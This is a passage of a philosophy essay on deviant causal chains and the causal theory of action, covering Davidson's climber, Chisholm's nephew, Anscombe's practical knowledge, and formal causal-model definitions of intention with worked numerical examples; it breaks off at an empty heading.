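Keil's second argument is based on his view that deviant chains deviate from the intention as the agent would specify it afterwards. He calls this bad news for the causal theory, which requires the same attitudes to cause the behaviour and to explain it. The gunman's protest comes too late to have caused the shot. But Keil also says that the gunman's state of mind when he fired already fixed what he would say. A causal theorist could therefore use that earlier state as the standard for whether the killing went as intended, even if it played no part in causing the shot. The definition would then rely on what the agent would accept as doing the thing as he meant to, so it would hardly be reductive.

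### Leaving the details to science

Alvin Goldman wrote in 1970 that wants and beliefs cause intentional action in a "characteristic" way, that a full account of this way would require a lot of neurophysiology, and that it would be unfair to expect such an account from a philosophical analysis. On his view, philosophers need only say that the attitudes must cause the behaviour in the normal way, and can leave scientists to find out what that way is. This strategy is known as Gricean deference, after a similar proposal by Paul Grice about perception.

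Keil replies that the distinction between normal and deviant processes is not found in nature. The climber's nerves obey the same laws as anyone else's. Before neuroscientists could look for what deviant chains have in common, someone would have to tell them which chains are deviant, by referring to what people intended. The processes picked out this way might have nothing physical in common.

This warning is fair, but it doesn't show that deference must fail. Physiologists can tell a healthy heart from a diseased one, even though that distinction isn't part of physics. Having to pick out the examples in everyday terms first doesn't matter either, since people could pick out water long before chemists knew what it was. Whether nervous movements differ in some uniform way from intended ones is a question for research.

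Alfred Mele tried to show what a favourable answer would look like. He imagined beings whose motor system sends specific instructions to their muscles when they form an intention to act now. The system shuts down if anything interferes with the normal process. Nervousness contains no instructions for particular muscles, so it could not make a climber built like this drop his partner. Mele left open whether humans are built this way.

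Löhrer gives reasons to think they are not. Some athletes need the excitement of competition to perform at their best, and some choir singers need the tension of a concert to stay in tune. They still do intentionally what they set out to do, although their nerves are part of the cause. Scott Sehon, a critic of the causal theory, adds the example of a pianist playing a very fast run. Her intention to play it may stop having any effect before she reaches the end. One of Mele's beings would then stop playing, but she plays the whole run intentionally.

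Even if scientists found a uniform difference, it would help only with basic deviance, because nothing malfunctions in the gunman or in someone who acts on the wrong person by mistake.

### Can separate parts rule out accidents?

Horst (2015) argues in *Actions and accidents* that the difficulty is systematic. When people act intentionally, it is no accident that they are doing what they intend, and he thinks the causal theory is poorly suited to explaining this.

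Paul (2011) describes the weakness in *Deviant Formal Causation*, although she ultimately defends a causal theory. In the theory, an intention makes the agent move, and its content specifies what the agent is to do. These roles are separable, since someone can picture building a squirrel house while merely wishing for one. We can therefore construct a deviant case by imagining that an intention produces an involuntary reaction that happens to be just what the agent intended. If causing and matching are independent, they can always coincide by chance. Adding a third independent condition doesn't solve the problem, because all three could still coincide by chance.

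This is a good explanation of why the counterexamples keep coming, but it doesn't prove that they always will, because a new condition need not be independent of the first two. Sensitivity, for instance, links them, and so excludes the climber, whose movement matches his intention only by accident. But it fails to exclude Peacocke's neurophysiologist, who makes sure the agent's movement matches the agent's intention. So a theory could rule out accidental matching completely and still get this case wrong.

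Horst proposes that an intention is a special kind of cause, to which it is essential that it represents its effect. He therefore rejects the standard causal theory but still holds that intentions are causes. The climber's intention does cause his hands to open, but presumably not as this special kind of cause. Explaining the difference may be as hard as explaining "in the right way". Horst could treat this difference as basic, in which case he and Davidson would agree that intentions cause actions in a way that we cannot analyze into parts.

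### Anscombe and practical knowledge

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is the source of the main rival to the causal theory. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm up and down to pump poisoned water into a house's tank. If we keep asking him why, he says that he is working the pump, then that he is filling the tank, and then that he is poisoning the people who live there. His answers arrange what he is doing into means and ends. He can give them without observing himself, and his action is intentional under the descriptions he would give in this way. If he sincerely says that he wasn't aware of doing something, he was not doing it intentionally.

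Anscombe called this practical knowledge and, borrowing from Aquinas, described it as "the cause of what it understands". Many of her followers take this to mean a formal cause, which makes a thing the kind of thing it is, rather than an efficient cause, which brings it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who takes a break from writing a letter to cook a snack. While she cooks, she is still writing the letter in a broad sense. This is true because of her understanding of herself as writing it, which guides how she goes on, rather than because of her movements at the stove.

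If that is right, there is no neutral event that counts as an action or an accident depending on its history, because an action has a structure that an accident lacks. The climber has to find out that his hands are opening, much as a bystander would. He does not know it as a step in something he is doing, so he is not letting go intentionally. So the theory needs no further clause about how his intention caused the movement.

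The most obvious objection is that people can do things intentionally without knowing they are doing them. Davidson's man with the carbon paper is an example, unless his success is too lucky to be intentional. Some philosophers who draw on Anscombe have given up some of her more ambitious claims in response to such criticisms.

Paul objects instead that the view has a deviance problem of its own. She compares two gardeners, based on Anscombe's man at the pump. They make the same movements, and both know that the water is poisoned and that people will drink it. One wants to kill them. The other says that he didn't care about that and only wanted to earn his pay. The first intends the poisoning, whereas for the second it is a foreseen side effect. Yet each knows without observation that he is poisoning the household. If this knowledge determines what they are doing intentionally, both are intentionally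 poisoning people. Paul calls this "deviant formal causation".

She considers three responses. The first is that the gardeners would answer the question "Why?" differently, but people often deny meaning to do things that they fully meant to do, so something has to make their answers true. The second is that the poison may have played no part in the indifferent gardener's practical reasoning, but he did take it into account when he decided to go ahead, even if he gave it no weight. The third is to accept, as Henry Sidgwick did, that people intend everything they foresee, but Anscombe herself called that view obviously incorrect.

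Their desires do not reliably separate the cases either. The second gardener might be a reluctant sadist who would enjoy the deaths but do nothing extra to bring them about. In an example of Jonathan Bennett's, a bomber who wants to terrorise a population needs the civilians only to *appear* dead until the war ends, so if we went by what he needs, their deaths would be a side effect.

Paul's own solution is to treat an intention as a practical commitment rather than a kind of belief. If the household switched to bottled water, the murderous gardener would look for another way to poison them, while the indifferent one would keep pumping. She argues that the murderous gardener's commitment causes and explains this difference.

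This is a good account of what separates the gardeners, but it counts more against treating intentions as beliefs than in favour of the causal theory. Paul recognises that it applies equally to causal theorists such as David Velleman and Kieran Setiya, who also treat intentions as belief-like. The commitments in her account could also unnerve someone, so they don't solve the problem of the climber. An Anscombean could reply that the murderous gardener knows he is pumping *in order to* poison people and the other does not. Paul would object that this takes aims for granted. That objection is fair if the Anscombean has promised to explain aims in other terms, but Davidson also took "in the right way" for granted.

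### Explaining actions by their goals

Sehon and other teleologists say that we explain an action by the agent's goal, and that such explanations do not reduce to causal ones. On this view, causal theorists struggle to define deviance because it is not a causal notion. A chain is deviant when the behaviour was not directed at the result, and words like "directed" and "controlled" belong to explanations by goals. If causal theorists need these words to exclude the climber, they have conceded that explanations by goals do not reduce to causal ones.

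Sehon also says that we find the goal by looking for an aim that the behaviour would serve well and that would be worth pursuing from the agent's point of view, given everything else we know about the agent. This method can't be applied mechanically. If a man connects his new car battery in a way that melts the cables, it is simpler to suppose that he made a mistake than that he meant to ruin them. Ruining the cables is the aim his behaviour serves best, but it would make no sense given the rest of what he does.

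Causal theorists respond by asking what makes the haircut, rather than the cream soda, Larry's reason for going to the barber. Mele named this question Davidson's challenge. When teleologists appeal to what Larry would have done in other circumstances, causal theorists ask what makes those conditionals true. Löhrer suspects that this second question merely repeats the demand for a causal explanation.

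Mele also objects that the conditionals might hold even if someone were manipulating the person, who would then only seem to be acting. This objection is stronger, because the conditionals do hold for the neurophysiologist's patient, whose body would have moved differently if his aim had been different. So teleologists also need to explain why his movements are not his own actions.

Davidson also may not meet his own challenge. Keil observes that Davidson picks the reason that gives the most plausible explanation and then simply calls it the cause. Löhrer reports a related criticism by G. F. Schueler. If causation relates events however we describe them, as Davidson held, then saying that one event caused another does not establish that it did so *as* a desire for a haircut. A causal theorist can avoid this by saying that the desire caused the trip in virtue of its content, but must then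 explain what that means, which was the difficulty with Schlosser's account.

Löhrer raises another problem for Sehon's method. People who deliberate usually start with an end and look for a means, whereas Sehon starts with the behaviour and looks for an end that would make sense of it. Löhrer compares this to the morality that Pascal satirised, in which a man who wants to fight a duel need only find an acceptable purpose for it, such as defending his honour instead of taking revenge. One piece of behaviour can serve many ends, and people can reach one end in many ways. The teleologist therefore has a problem much like deviance, because it can be hard to tell whether someone reached their goal by a strange route or was pursuing a different goal.

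Löhrer himself suggests treating an end as a rule that determines what means would count as carrying it out. There would then be a standard way of doing each thing, and we could compare unusual ways with it. He admits that this suits making things according to a set procedure better than going to a café to meet friends.

### Control without mental causes

Di Nucci thinks the deviant cases count against the causal theory even if someone eventually finds a way to exclude them. The cases are convincing because the agent lacks control, over the rope in one case and over the pigs in the other. This suggests that control is necessary for intentional action and, if so, that causation by the right mental states cannot be sufficient. He grants that our intuitions might contain a condition that the correct theory does not, and that a causal theorist might account for control in some other way. Given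 these concessions, the argument refutes only the bare definition, which Davidson never accepted.

Following Frankfurt, he proposes to define action by guidance and to drop the requirement that particular mental states cause it. He does not deny that intentions exist or that they may help cause what people do. He strengthens his case about the driver who lets the car coast by drawing on Carolina Sartorio's work on omissions. A bystander sees a child drowning and does not jump in. Sartorio argues that the bystander fails to jump in because he did not form an intention to do so, not because he formed an intention *not* to. If coasting is likewise a failure to intervene, an intention to coast does not explain it.

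The example raises a problem for anyone who says that an intention must cause everything we do intentionally. The problem may not extend to raising an arm or letting go of a rope, where something has to make the body move. A causal theorist could treat omissions separately and keep the theory for movements.

Control is also not as clear a test as Di Nucci needs. A gunman who *plans* to kill his enemy by stampeding the pigs cannot control them once they are running, but he seems to kill intentionally. Di Nucci says that intuitions may differ, and that on some accounts people cannot intend what they believe they will not achieve. That would deal with a gunman who thinks his plan is hopeless, but not with one who knows the pigs' habits and expects his plan to work. If the second gunman has control because he can predict the herd, control begins to look like having a good plan and following it.

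Di Nucci suggests explaining guidance by the agent's dispositions to intervene. But a disposition can also operate in the wrong way. Someone might be disposed to correct a slipping grip only because panic makes his fingers clench at the right moment. We would then have to add that the disposition must operate in the right way.

### Which conclusion the failures support

Löhrer concludes that the two sides have reached a stalemate, because causal theorists have no causal notion of deviance and teleologists have trouble deciding what would have happened in other circumstances. Paul agrees that deviance is a problem for everyone but denies that the two sides are in an equally good position. Paul argues that a causal theorist can accept that people usually know what they are doing without observing themselves, but Anscombeans still have to explain how a thought makes a body move. It is hard to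 see how they could do so without efficient causes.

That seems right, and it counts against concluding that the causal theory is false. The lack of a definition of the right kind of causing does not show that the theory is false, especially when its rivals also rely on notions they cannot define. Refuting the theory would require a clear case of someone who moves intentionally without their attitudes causally contributing to the movement. The examples of coasting drivers and passive bystanders are not quite such cases.

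The second conclusion, that the theory is true but has no reductive definition, has much better support. That support comes mainly from the record of failed attempts, because neither Davidson's argument from laws nor the argument from separate parts rules out every possible definition. Someone who accepts this conclusion can still say that the climber did not act, and can point to what went wrong in his case. But they have to judge each new kind of chain individually, which a definition written as a set of equations does not allow.

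## What formal definitions say about the climber and the nephew

Computer scientists who want a machine to reason about intention need a definition it can apply without a person judging each deviant causal chain. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) says that reaching consensus on such a definition is an open problem, and notes that Shoham and Leyton-Brown called the attempt "the road to hell" in their book on multiagent systems. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner work out what an agent intends from the agent's preferences and beliefs about causes. They argue that their definitions give the right answer about both Davidson's climber and Chisholm's nephew.

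### Causes as equations

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations that link them. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Let *A* be 1 if the bystander pulls the lever and 0 if not, *F* be 1 if the five die, and *S* be 1 if the person on the side track dies. Then *F* = 1 − *A* and *S* = *A*. To find out what would have happened if the bystander had acted differently, one replaces the equation for *A* with the other value, which is called an intervention, and solves the remaining equations. Background variables determine whatever the equations leave open. A causal setting is a model together with values for its background variables.

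Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, an event that in fact produced a result in a particular case. Roughly, an event is an actual cause of a result if both happened, the result would not have happened if the event had been different, and the event contains nothing superfluous. When we change the event, we may hold some other variables at their actual values, so the definition also works when there is a backup. If Suzy throws a rock and shatters a bottle, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't, the bottle would have shattered either way. But if we remove Suzy's throw and hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause.

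To get from causes to intentions, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the probabilities that the agent gives to different causal settings before acting, and a utility for each complete way things could turn out. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ Pr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

where the sum runs over the settings *s* that the agent considers possible, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in *s*.

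### From preferences to intentions

Their Definition 4.1 concerns actions. An agent intended an action *a* if, and only if:

1. the agent performed *a*;
2. the agent had at least one other action available; and
3. EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*a*′) for every available action *a*′.

Because of the second condition, someone with epilepsy does not intend to have a seizure.

Their Definition 4.4 concerns the variables that an agent is trying to affect. The basic idea is that people intend an effect if they would have had no reason to act had they been sure of getting it anyway. Let EU(*a*′, *O*′ as under *a*) be the expected utility of doing *a*′ while an intervention gives the variables in *O*′ the values they would have had under *a*. An agent intends to affect the variables *O* by doing *a* if, and only if, there is a set *O*′ that includes *O* such that:

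1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′, *O*′ as under *a*) for at least one action *a*′ in the reference set; and
2. no smaller part of *O*′ meets that condition.

The reference set contains the alternative actions compared with the chosen one. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a man plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. To the man, Rufus's death is worth 100 and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose the bomb is certain to kill both of them and he puts his chance of going to jail at one in ten. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and the man would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If only Sibella were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 0 and he would still plant it, so her death is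 a side effect.

The larger set *O*′ is for people who act for several reasons. If the man values each death at 50, planting the bomb is still worth 80. If one death were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth only 50 and he would still plant the bomb, but if both were guaranteed, doing nothing would be worth 100 and he would not. He therefore intends to affect both whether Rufus dies and whether Sibella dies.

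The choice of reference set can change which outcomes count as intended. Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund 5 schools and 4 clinics, or 2 schools and 5 clinics, or nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He picks the first programme, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8. If the reference set includes the second programme, guaranteeing him the 5 schools makes that programme worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the first, so the definition implies that he intended to affect only the schools. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, he intended to affect both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner prefer the second answer, and they often recommend comparing an action with the default of doing nothing, sometimes together with what society would regard as the moral choice.

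Their Definition 4.8 picks out the particular outcome. An agent intends to bring about the outcome *O* = *o* by doing *a* if, and only if:

1. the agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a*;
2. the agent gives some probability above zero to *a*'s leading to *O* = *o*; and
3. no other value of *O* that the agent thinks *a* might lead to has a higher expected utility.

A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a lung cancer patient therefore intends to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the operation causes it. The third condition seems too strict because, as Ashton (2021) points out in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, an outcome may be merely good enough. The comparisons may also require an agent to assign utilities to impossible combinations, such as an insurance payment for an explosion that never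 happened, and Ashton asks what those utilities should be.

Definition 4.1 applies only after the agent has performed the action. Definitions 4.4 and 4.8 depend only on what the agent believed and wanted beforehand, so someone can intend an outcome that never occurs. None of the three defines achieving an outcome intentionally. The analysis of the two classic cases relies mostly on Definition 4.1.

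### The climber's missing alternative

According to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, the climber had no alternative by the time he let go of the rope, so he did not intend to let go. They add that if he had not become upset, he might have let go intentionally at the same moment, because he would have had other options.

They give a different reason for the nephew, whom they call Louis. Louis thought the pedestrian was extremely unlikely to be his uncle, so he would have preferred not to run him over. He therefore did not intend to run the pedestrian over, and did not intend his uncle to die when he did.

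They could have said that the nephew had no alternative either, since he had lost control of the car. Their actual reason works only because he doesn't know who is in the road. If he recognised his uncle just as his agitation made him lose control, he would be in much the same position as the climber.

Some invented numbers show how Definition 4.1 treats this change. Let killing his uncle be worth 100 to the nephew, killing a stranger −200, and hitting nobody 0, and let *p* be the probability that he gives to the pedestrian's being his uncle. Then

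EU(hitting the pedestrian) = 100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200.

In Chisholm's version, *p* is close to 0, so hitting the pedestrian is worth about −200 and steering away is better. Once *p* reaches two thirds, hitting him is at least as good as steering away. If the nephew recognises his uncle, *p* is 1 and hitting him is worth 100. Definition 4.1 then implies that the nephew intended to run him over, provided that steering away counts as available, even though the car skids in the same way whatever *p* is.

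Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can avoid this result by saying that steering away was not available, which is reasonable for a skidding car. But the nephew's probabilities and utilities don't determine which actions the model should include. The modeller has to leave out steering away because the nephew has lost control, so the definition reproduces a judgment that the modeller has already made. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge this kind of dependence when they say that whether someone acting at gunpoint intended the action depends on whether the model includes the option of refusing and being shot.

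The presence of an alternative also doesn't show that the agent's preference produced the action. Imagine a man who is about to press a button and would rather press it than do anything else. Before he does, his finger twitches and presses it. He had an alternative, since he could have stepped back a moment earlier, and pressing the button had the highest expected utility, but he did not press it intentionally. A defender would correctly reply that the twitch was not an action and so should not be a value of the action variable, but basic deviance is about the difference between a twitch and an action.

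Acting intentionally also doesn't seem to require an alternative. Suppose a calm climber decides to let go of the rope and does so, unaware that a third man would have prised his fingers open if he had tried to hold on. He could not have kept hold of the rope, yet he let go intentionally. One could reply that he could still have *tried* to hold on, and that the available actions are really things to try. The definition would then also classify the nervous climber correctly, because he never tried to let go. But it would depend on a notion of trying that already separates action from mere movement.

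In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's causal models, a background variable determines which action the agent takes. The agent's probabilities and utilities are not variables in the model, and no equation connects them to the action. We can therefore use Definition 4.1 to check whether the agent did what he most wanted to do, but not whether he did it because he wanted to. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that agents maximise expected utility, and an agent who always does so does what he most wants to do because he wants to. The climber is a counterexample because he isn't choosing anything when his hands open.

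### Putting the intention into the model

One could try to repair the definition by adding a variable *I* for the agent's intention and requiring it to be an actual cause of the movement. In an ordinary release of a rope, the intention produces a motor command *C*, which produces the movement *G*, so *C* = *I* and *G* = *C*. In the climber's case, the intention produces nervousness *N*, which produces the movement, so *N* = *I* and *G* = *N*. If each variable is either 1 or 0, the two pairs of equations differ only in one letter. The intention is an actual cause of the movement in both cases, and no definition based only on the form of the equations could distinguish them.

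More detailed variables help distinguish the climber's case from ordinary action. Let *I* have the values "hold on", "let go now" and "let go on a count of three". In the ordinary case, the movement matches the intention for all three values, but the climber's nervousness opens his hands at once for either intention to let go. Peacocke and Bishop's sensitivity condition requires the movement to match the intention in this way, and structural equations express that requirement naturally.

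They also inherit its main counterexample, Peacocke's neurophysiologist. *G* follows *I* for every value, and the only new variable is the neurophysiologist's decision, which copies *I* as reliably as a nerve would. To exclude the case, the modeller would have to label that variable as another person's intention and add a rule about such variables. That rule would still have to allow the case of Bishop's assistant with the broken wires.

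### Intention in the agent's own model

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, developed Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's approach further. Their models mark some variables as decisions and some as utilities, and represent the agent's behaviour as a policy, which is a rule for deciding on the basis of what the agent observes. The main change is that an agent intends outcomes in particular settings, instead of having one intention that covers all of them. Under their Definition 6, an agent who follows a policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of the variables *O* in a setting *e* if, and only if:

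1. *O* belongs to a set of variables *Y*, each of which comes with a set of settings, and *e* is among the settings for every variable in *O*;
2. E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with *Y* fixed as under π], for some alternative policy π′ in the reference set; and
3. neither *Y* nor any of the sets of settings could be smaller.

In the second condition, E stands for expected value and U for total utility, and "fixed" means that each variable in *Y* takes the value it would have had under π, but only in its own settings. Ward and colleagues give the example of a spy who signals the position of minefields to lure submarines into them. In some settings the signal never arrives, and a submarine wanders into a minefield by chance. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever the spy did.

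They argue that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's Definition 4.8 gets such cases wrong. A recommender algorithm tries to maximise the time a user spends watching, and its best outcome is that the user falls asleep with the app on, which it cannot affect. Definition 4.8 implies that the algorithm intends to bring about watching where the user falls asleep, because that is the best outcome, but not where its choice of content keeps the user watching. Definition 6 implies the opposite in both cases.

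They prove in Theorem 7 that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of it in the agent's subjective model, which represents the agent's beliefs. They do this by checking the parts of the definition of an actual cause. The decision and the outcome both occur in the setting *e*. A different decision would have led to a different outcome. If the alternative policy had led to the same outcome in *e*, fixing the outcome there would have made no difference, and *e* could have been left out of the set of settings, which the third condition of Definition 6 rules out. Finally, the cause is a single decision, so it has no superfluous parts.

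The proof establishes more than the theorem states, because it never holds another variable fixed, which the Billy case requires. The agent's beliefs must imply that the outcome depends on the decision. It follows that an assassin does not intentionally cause the victim's death if he is certain that a colleague would otherwise kill the victim. This seems wrong, though one could avoid it by adding a separate variable for death by the assassin's own bullet.

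The theorem also concerns only what the agent believes. Someone who shoots a dead man, thinking he is alive, can meet Definition 6 for the man's death. So the label "intentionally causes" is misleading if it is taken to mean achieving something intentionally. Ward and colleagues say that they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, and that this differs from intentional action. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition of this kind from Ward and colleagues, but summarises the theorem as saying that the action was an actual cause of the outcome, without mentioning the subjective model. On that reading, the theorem would guarantee a real causal connection, which no fact about an agent's beliefs could do.

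### The nephew's two models

Ward and colleagues discuss Chisholm's nephew to show why the model must be subjective. In an objective model, the pedestrian is his uncle, but in the nephew's model they are two people, and running over the pedestrian has no effect on his uncle. Since only the nephew's model counts, he neither intended to run over the pedestrian nor intentionally caused his uncle's death by doing so.

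This deals well with the mistaken identity and with the variant in which the nephew calmly drives at a man he takes for a business rival. But it does not handle the loss of control. If the nephew recognises his uncle, his model contains only one person, and his uncle's death depends on where the car goes. If the uncle were certain to die anyway, steering away would be at least as good as hitting him. Definition 6 then implies that the nephew intentionally causes his uncle's death, provided the modeller treats the car's path as the nephew's decision.

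Ward and colleagues' definition handles the nephew's case better than Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's because it is relative to settings. The modeller can add a background variable for loss of control. In the settings where the nephew loses control, the car hits his uncle whatever he decides, so the theorem implies that he does not intentionally cause the death there, just as the spy does not when the signal never arrives. This is a good treatment of the case as long as the nephew knows he has lost control.

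But the nephew may not realise that he has lost control. He recognises his uncle just as the car begins to skid, and for a moment he may believe that he could still steer away. The subjective model then has no setting in which he has lost control, so his decision seems to make a difference, and Definition 6 again wrongly implies that he acted intentionally. His ignorance might make him more willing to blame himself, but it doesn't make the skid intentional. The definition fails here because it depends only on what the agent believes, while whether he is in control depends on the facts.

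Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version for testing AI systems, which leaves out the agent's beliefs and depends on whether the agent would have behaved differently if the outcome had been guaranteed. The climber passes this test for the wrong reason. If his companion had been certain to fall anyway, the climber would never have thought of dropping him, so he would not have lost his nerve and loosened his grip.

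### Commitment to a plan

An older approach builds the way an outcome must come about into the intention itself. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal, and treated intention as a kind of commitment. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, reproduce their definition of intending an outcome *p*, which amounts to this:

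Intend(*p*) ≡ Commit(∃*e*: *B* ∧ ¬*C*, then *e*, then *p*)

"Commit" stands for a persistent goal, which the agent keeps until they believe it is achieved or impossible. *B* means the agent believes some course of action is under way that will result in *p*. *C* means the agent has chosen that *e* itself should not result in *p*. So the agent is committed to having done something, *e*, that results in *p*, and just before the agent does it, *B* must be true and *C* false.

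Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that Cohen and Levesque needed the condition on *C* because of cases like the nephew's. On his way to his uncle's house, the nephew believes that he has begun a course of action that will end in his uncle's death, so *B* is true, but the condition on *C* excludes the collision. In this logic, agents can choose only among futures they believe possible, so anything an agent firmly believes about the future is part of what the agent chooses. The nephew takes it for granted that the drive itself won't kill his uncle, so in this technical sense he has "chosen" that it won't. The collision therefore kills his uncle without fulfilling his intention, which he must now give up as impossible.

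This formula explains well why the nephew could truthfully say that he never did what he set out to do. But it fails in the changed case, where the nephew sees his uncle and realises that the skid is about to kill him. He then believes that what is happening will result in the death, he has not chosen otherwise, and the skid and the death follow. The formula requires the belief to come *before* the event but does not require it to guide the event. A climber who realises at the last instant that his hands are about to open also satisfies the formula, unless one insists that the opening of his hands is not something he does.

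Creel and colleagues revised the definition to answer objections from Munindar Singh. One was that the definition required agents to know in advance every step by which they would fulfil an intention. Their weaker, future-directed intention is a persistent goal of having done something that results in *p*. This is an improvement, because agents can now intend an outcome before working out how to reach it. But Chisholm's original collision fulfils this weaker intention, because the nephew has done something that resulted in his uncle's death. The revised theory also defines a stronger intention, which adds the belief that a particular action will now bring about *p*. The nephew in the changed case has this belief, but the original nephew lacks it.

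### Freak results and long shots

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, approaches the subject from criminal law and lists what a definition of intent should deliver. Three of the requirements bear on deviance and luck:

- An agent does not intend accidental or freakish results of an action that the agent could not have predicted.
- An intended result must be foreseeable to the agent, but it need not be likely. Ashton's example, which comes from Alexander and Kessler, is the "Cowardly Jackal", an assassin who shoots from so far away that he knows he will probably miss. If he hits his target, the long odds should not protect him.
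- Intent does not depend on success, since people can attempt crimes and fail.

The requirements about freak results and long odds show that probability alone cannot identify deviance. A direct hit from an enormous distance may be no more likely than a missed shot that kills the victim by starting a stampede.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions satisfy the requirement about long odds, since any probability above zero will do. But Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win five million dollars, and would rather say that the person hopes to. Ashton says that nobody intends to win the lottery without buying a ticket, which suggests that someone who does buy one can intend to win. "Hopes" is probably more natural for the lottery, but it would be odd for the assassin, who aims at his victim and fires.

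Ward and colleagues say that their definition meets all three requirements, and they cite the theorem about actual causes as the reason it excludes freak results. The definition does exclude results that the agent's model did not connect with the decision at all, but it does not exclude an expected result that came about by a freak route. The gunman's model connected his shot with the man's death, and only the pigs were missing from it. If intent does not depend on success, a definition of intent should not exclude his case, because he intended the death when he fired.

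Ashton's own definition of direct intent has four conditions: the agent could have acted otherwise, could observe or infer the result, judged that the action could foreseeably cause it, and either aimed at the result or had an alternative that seemed less likely to cause it. The nephew who recognises his uncle can foresee the result and wants it. As with Definition 4.1, only the condition about alternatives can exclude him.

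Ashton also gives a past-tense version of the definition, for use after the event, which requires the action to have "foreseeably caused" the result. The gunman meets this condition if it means only that the agent foresaw that the action could cause the result. He fails it if the result must also have come about in a way the agent foresaw, in which case the definition contains a rough version of plan-matching. Ashton's comments suggest the first reading, since the past-tense definition is supposed to differ from the other version only in tense.

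### Acting because of a belief

*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) presents a definition from the legal theorist Antony Duff that contains the causal condition Definition 4.1 lacks. On Duff's definition, a person acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want the result, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. The man whose finger twitches does not meet this definition, because his beliefs did not cause the twitch. The climber is harder to exclude, since his hands did open because of what he wanted and believed. If that counts as acting because of a belief, Duff's definition has the same problem that led Davidson to add "in the right way".

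*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* applies the definition to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. If one action proves more likely than another to lead to a rewarded result during training, the program becomes more likely to choose it. In a fairly definite sense, then, the trained program chooses the action because it leads to the result, although the paper raises the question of whether this stretches the word "belief" too far, since such a program may have no model of the world at all. Training explains why the program tends to choose the action, but a hardware fault could produce the same output on a particular occasion, and the training would then not be the reason for it.

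## A worked example of what the formal definitions leave out

Some invented numbers make it easier to see what the formal definitions do with the gunman and the pigs. Suppose that the gunman has noticed the herd and estimates the chances correctly. If he fires, one of three things will happen:

| Setting | Probability | Bullet hits | Herd tramples the man | Man dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On target | 0.6 | yes | no | yes |
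| Stampede | 0.004 | no | yes | yes |
| Harmless miss | 0.396 | no | no | no |

The man's death has a utility of 10 for the gunman, and the act of firing itself has a utility of −1. His only alternative, not firing, has a utility of 0. The expected utility of firing is therefore 10 × 0.604 − 1 = 5.04.

On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the gunman intends to affect an outcome if guaranteeing it would make not firing at least as good as firing, which is worth 5.04. Not firing would be worth 6.04 if the man were sure to die in every setting in which firing would kill him, and 6 if only the hits were guaranteed. The gunman therefore intends both the hit and the death. He does not intend the stampede, because guaranteeing only the stampede would make not firing worth 0.04.

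Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not define achieving something intentionally, but the obvious definition to build from the concepts they do define requires that the agent intended the result, that the result happened, and that the action was an actual cause of it. If the bullet kills the victim, all three requirements are met. They are also met if the pigs kill the victim, because the herd would have stayed where it was if the gunman had not fired.

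Their measure of blame doesn't separate the two killings either. Leaving aside the costs of the alternatives, it equals the amount by which the action raised the probability of the outcome, which is 0.604 in both cases. That is reasonable for blame, which they base on what the agent could expect beforehand, but it means nothing in their system depends on how the action led to the death.

### The price of a shot

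Ward and colleagues do better here because they give a definition under which an agent can cause an outcome intentionally in some settings and not in others. If the man were sure to die in settings with a total probability of *q*, not firing would be worth 10*q*, which matches the value of firing once *q* reaches 0.504. The on-target setting alone has a probability of 0.6, so the stampede setting is superfluous, and the definition excludes superfluous settings. The gunman therefore causes the death intentionally when the bullet hits but not when the pigs trample the man.

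This verdict is right, but it does not depend on the pigs' route to the victim. Suppose that firing does not itself reduce the gunman's utility. Firing is then worth 6.04, so *q* has to reach 0.604. The on-target setting falls just short, and only the two fatal settings together are enough. The definition now implies that the gunman intentionally causes the death when the pigs trample the man. The verdict of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition changes too. Guaranteeing the hits alone no longer makes not firing as good as firing, but guaranteeing both the hits and the stampede does, so the gunman now intends the stampede itself.

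The change occurs when a cartridge costs 0.04, the amount the pigs add to the value of firing (10 × 0.004). It is hard to believe that whether he killed the man intentionally could depend on the price of a cartridge.

The free-firing verdict has something in its favor. If every death by bullet were guaranteed, the gunman would still fire for the small extra chance that the pigs provide. In that sense the pigs are among his reasons, and Ward and colleagues set out to define the reasons for which an agent acts. But he would have fired the same way without the pigs, and he did nothing to make use of them.

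### Requiring the intended means

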